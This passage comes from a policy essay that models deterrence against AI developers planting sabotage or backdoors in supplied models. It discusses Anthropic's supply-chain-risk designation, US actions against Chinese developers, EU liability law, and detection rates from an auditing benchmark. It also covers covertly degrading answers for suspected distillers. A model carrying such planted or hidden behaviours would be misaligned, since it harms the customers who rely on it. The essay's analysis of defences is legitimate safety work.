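Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

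These figures come from the company, which had a strong incentive to present a large loss. The D.C. Circuit described the harm as "relatively contained" when it refused to suspend the exclusion in April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

Much of the difference comes from the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no statutory basis. The designation itself is much narrower. Government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The lawful part of L may therefore be fairly small for a company with many private customers, but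 the fear a designation causes among those customers can be expensive.

No audit had found sabotage in Claude, so in the inspection game this loss counts toward F, the loss from a false alarm. An exclusion that does not depend on any audit gives suppliers no extra reason to be honest.

### Measures against Chinese developers

US state and federal governments began to restrict the Chinese developer DeepSeek soon after its R1 model became popular in January 2025. Texas banned the company's app from state government devices that month, and other states followed. The defence authorisation act for 2026 ordered the military to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High-Flyer, from military systems. None of these measures required evidence of a planted behaviour.

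In July 2026, the US government seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, according to Lawfare's *Cybersecurity & Tech*. The list restricts what American companies may export to a foreign firm, but it does not stop Americans from downloading the firm's models. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that Zhipu, a Chinese developer already on the list, has since published a model that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology called the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

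On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes how these companies collected billions of tokens of output to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. They often hid behind intermediaries, and the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China's embassy had dismissed a similar White House accusation in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

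The advisory accuses these companies of copying, which is weak evidence about whether they would sabotage a customer's model. The accusation may still affect L, because a company that the US government has already accused of large-scale theft has less of a reputation to protect in the United States.

The advisory also recommends that American developers "subtly alter responses" to users they suspect of distillation, to make the copied answers less useful. This is close to a hidden behaviour. An honest customer who shares accounts or sends unusually many requests could look suspicious and receive worse answers without knowing it. An auditor who found such a difference between customers might well take it for sabotage.

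A joint report followed on 20 November, announced by the House Select Committee on China as *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). It compares Chinese models with telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think models will be harder to remove because adapted copies are hard to trace.

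The committee's report warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, which means d may be low. It recommends, among other things, building American alternatives, finding out which models are in use, sharing threat information and punishing illicit copying. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the report also cautions American companies against using Chinese models. The report cannot impose a penalty by itself. A bill that was moving through Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

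### Liability in the European Union

European law relies more on liability than on exclusion. The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. A court can presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

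The difficulty of proving intent therefore matters much less. In the earlier example, the deterrence threshold was 0.56 when the buyer had to prove intent. It falls to 0.24 if the buyer only has to identify the right supplier, which it could do 80% of the time.

However, the directive compensates only individuals. It covers death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. A bank that lost money because a sabotaged model wrote insecure code could not claim under the directive and would have to rely on its contract or national law. If the developer is outside the EU, an injured person can usually claim from the importer or the developer's European representative instead.

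The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity, so someone who uploads a sabotaged model as a hobby would not be liable under it. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the whole product, including the free part. This gives a European company a strong reason to audit any model it builds into a product, but it does not change the uploader's L.

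The Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) adds security duties for hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. Most other duties, including secure design and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a developer could gain €1 million from sabotage and would be fined €15 million if caught, just over a 6% chance of being caught would deter it.

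This act also excludes free software that nobody supplies commercially. Organisations that support open-source projects without selling them have lighter duties and face no fines. But a company that gives its weights away in order to sell cloud services may well count as a commercial supplier and fall under the act. A model available only through an API mostly falls outside it, unless the API is part of a product that the act covers.

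### How exclusion can weaken deterrence

A penalty deters a supplier only if honesty makes the penalty less likely. Suppose the supplier in the running example would lose 40 if caught: 30 in future government business and 10 from other customers. The government then announces that it will drop the supplier in six months, whatever an audit finds. The supplier now has only 10 to lose, but its models are still running in government systems and it can still gain 10 from sabotage. The probability of detection needed to deter sabotage rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so a government whose audits find half of all sabotage has to audit every version until the supplier is gone.

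After six months the government is safe from this supplier, but the supplier's other customers are less protected because it no longer has a government contract to lose. If sabotaging those customers would bring in 5, the audit probability needed to deter sabotage was 5/45, or 0.11, while the supplier had the contract. It is now 5/15, or 0.33, so the remaining customers have to audit three times as often for the same protection.

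Anthropic behaved differently from the supplier in this example. It repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another company, and it worked with other agencies on its new Mythos model while the lawsuits continued. It also had a large private business to protect, so the exclusion removed only part of its L. The calculation is more worrying for a supplier that depends on one government or is about to leave a market.

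Giving an excluded supplier a chance to regain the government's business would restore some of the lost deterrence. If the supplier believes good conduct gives it an even chance of doing so, it has 25 to lose instead of 10, and the threshold for its other customers falls from 0.33 to 0.17. Hegseth, however, announced that his decision was final.

Foreign developers that give their weights away can be hard to punish. A court cannot easily fine a company with no assets in the country, so the company risks only its sales. IANS reported that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, so their departure would cost those developers no direct revenue. A developer might still care about losing users, because widespread use attracts paying cloud customers and outside programmers.

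This may be changing. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which the House committees describe as the start of an attempt to profit from dependence. These agreements also give the developers foreign income that they would lose if caught. A buyer that pays for a model and can withhold part of the payment has more influence over the developer than one that downloads it for free.

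### When exclusion is the better choice

The best argument for exclusion is that deterrence may not be possible. At a hearing in May, one D.C. Circuit judge called Claude "a fundamental black box" and another worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If an audit finds only 5% of planted behaviours, a supplier would have to lose 19 times its gain when caught to be deterred, even if the buyer audited every model.

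The buyer then has to judge how likely the supplier is to be dishonest. Suppose undetected sabotage would cost the buyer 100 and the next-best model is worth 5 less to it. Excluding the supplier is worthwhile if the chance of sabotage is above 5%. An audit that costs 1 and catches sabotage 5% of the time hardly changes this calculation, because it is worth buying only if the chance of sabotage exceeds 20%. If audits caught sabotage 50% of the time, the buyer could deter the supplier in the running example by committing to audits that cost 0.4 on average, and keep the better model.

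A buyer can't decide which supplier to exclude only on the ground that sabotage is hard to detect. Every large model is a black box, as the government conceded in Anthropic's case, and a buyer that excluded all of them would have no AI. The buyer needs a reason to think that one supplier is more likely to commit sabotage than the others. A government's power to give a developer secret orders is such a reason. A developer's public disagreement with its customer is a much weaker one, because a company that plans sabotage has little to gain from drawing attention to itself.

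To exclude a supplier, the buyer must also be able to recognise a model's origin. Identity tests that need few resources can often help, but they may fail on a heavily retrained and renamed copy. The official guidance described in Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* treats training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services as separate sources of risk, so a ban on one developer's name covers only part of the chain.

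Replacing the excluded models may be expensive. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese models with open weights. The House committees found that American developers had no open-weight model that competed on both price and performance. The extra cost may exceed any plausible harm from sabotage for a small company that uses a model to sort restaurant photographs, but probably not for a defence ministry.

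### What different suppliers have to lose

The table compares three kinds of supplier by the ratio of loss to gain, L/g. The figure for a listed company is based on Volkswagen, whose net loss was about 30 times the gain that German prosecutors calculated. The other two figures are invented. The last column assumes that a buyer can hold the supplier responsible for only one in five detected acts of sabotage.

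| Supplier | L/g | Threshold if blame is certain | Threshold if blame succeeds one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company with assets within the court's reach | 30 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| State-backed foreign developer that bears its own losses | 2 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| The same developer, if its government repays 80% of the losses | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Anonymous uploader | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

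If an auditor examined every model with a 22.2% detection rate, the rate for AuditBench's hardest models, it would deter the listed company even when blame is uncertain, but it would deter no one else in the table. If the auditor used AuditBench's best tool, which found 58% of planted behaviours, it would also deter the state-backed developer, but only if that developer bore its own losses and the blame was clear.

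The listed company's figure is probably too high for planning. Volkswagen had sold about eleven million affected cars, had deceived regulators directly and could not plausibly call its software an accident. A developer whose model wrote slightly worse code for some customers could deny intent and might settle for far less. If it expected to lose only three times its gain, the threshold would be 0.25 if blame were certain and 0.63 if the chance of blame were one in five.

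State-backed developers differ widely in how much they could lose. Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong and sells cloud services around the world, so a proven backdoor could cause it large losses that its government might not repay. A small laboratory that lives on state funds and sells nothing abroad is closer to the third row. A buyer can therefore estimate L much better from a developer's foreign income and assets than from the label "Chinese developer".

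Higher fines don't deter anonymous uploaders, because nobody can collect them. A platform such as Hugging Face could raise their L by requiring a deposit or a verified identity before letting a model reach a wide audience. A buyer can also decline to run any model whose uploader has nothing to lose, which excludes suppliers based on what they have at stake rather than their nationality.
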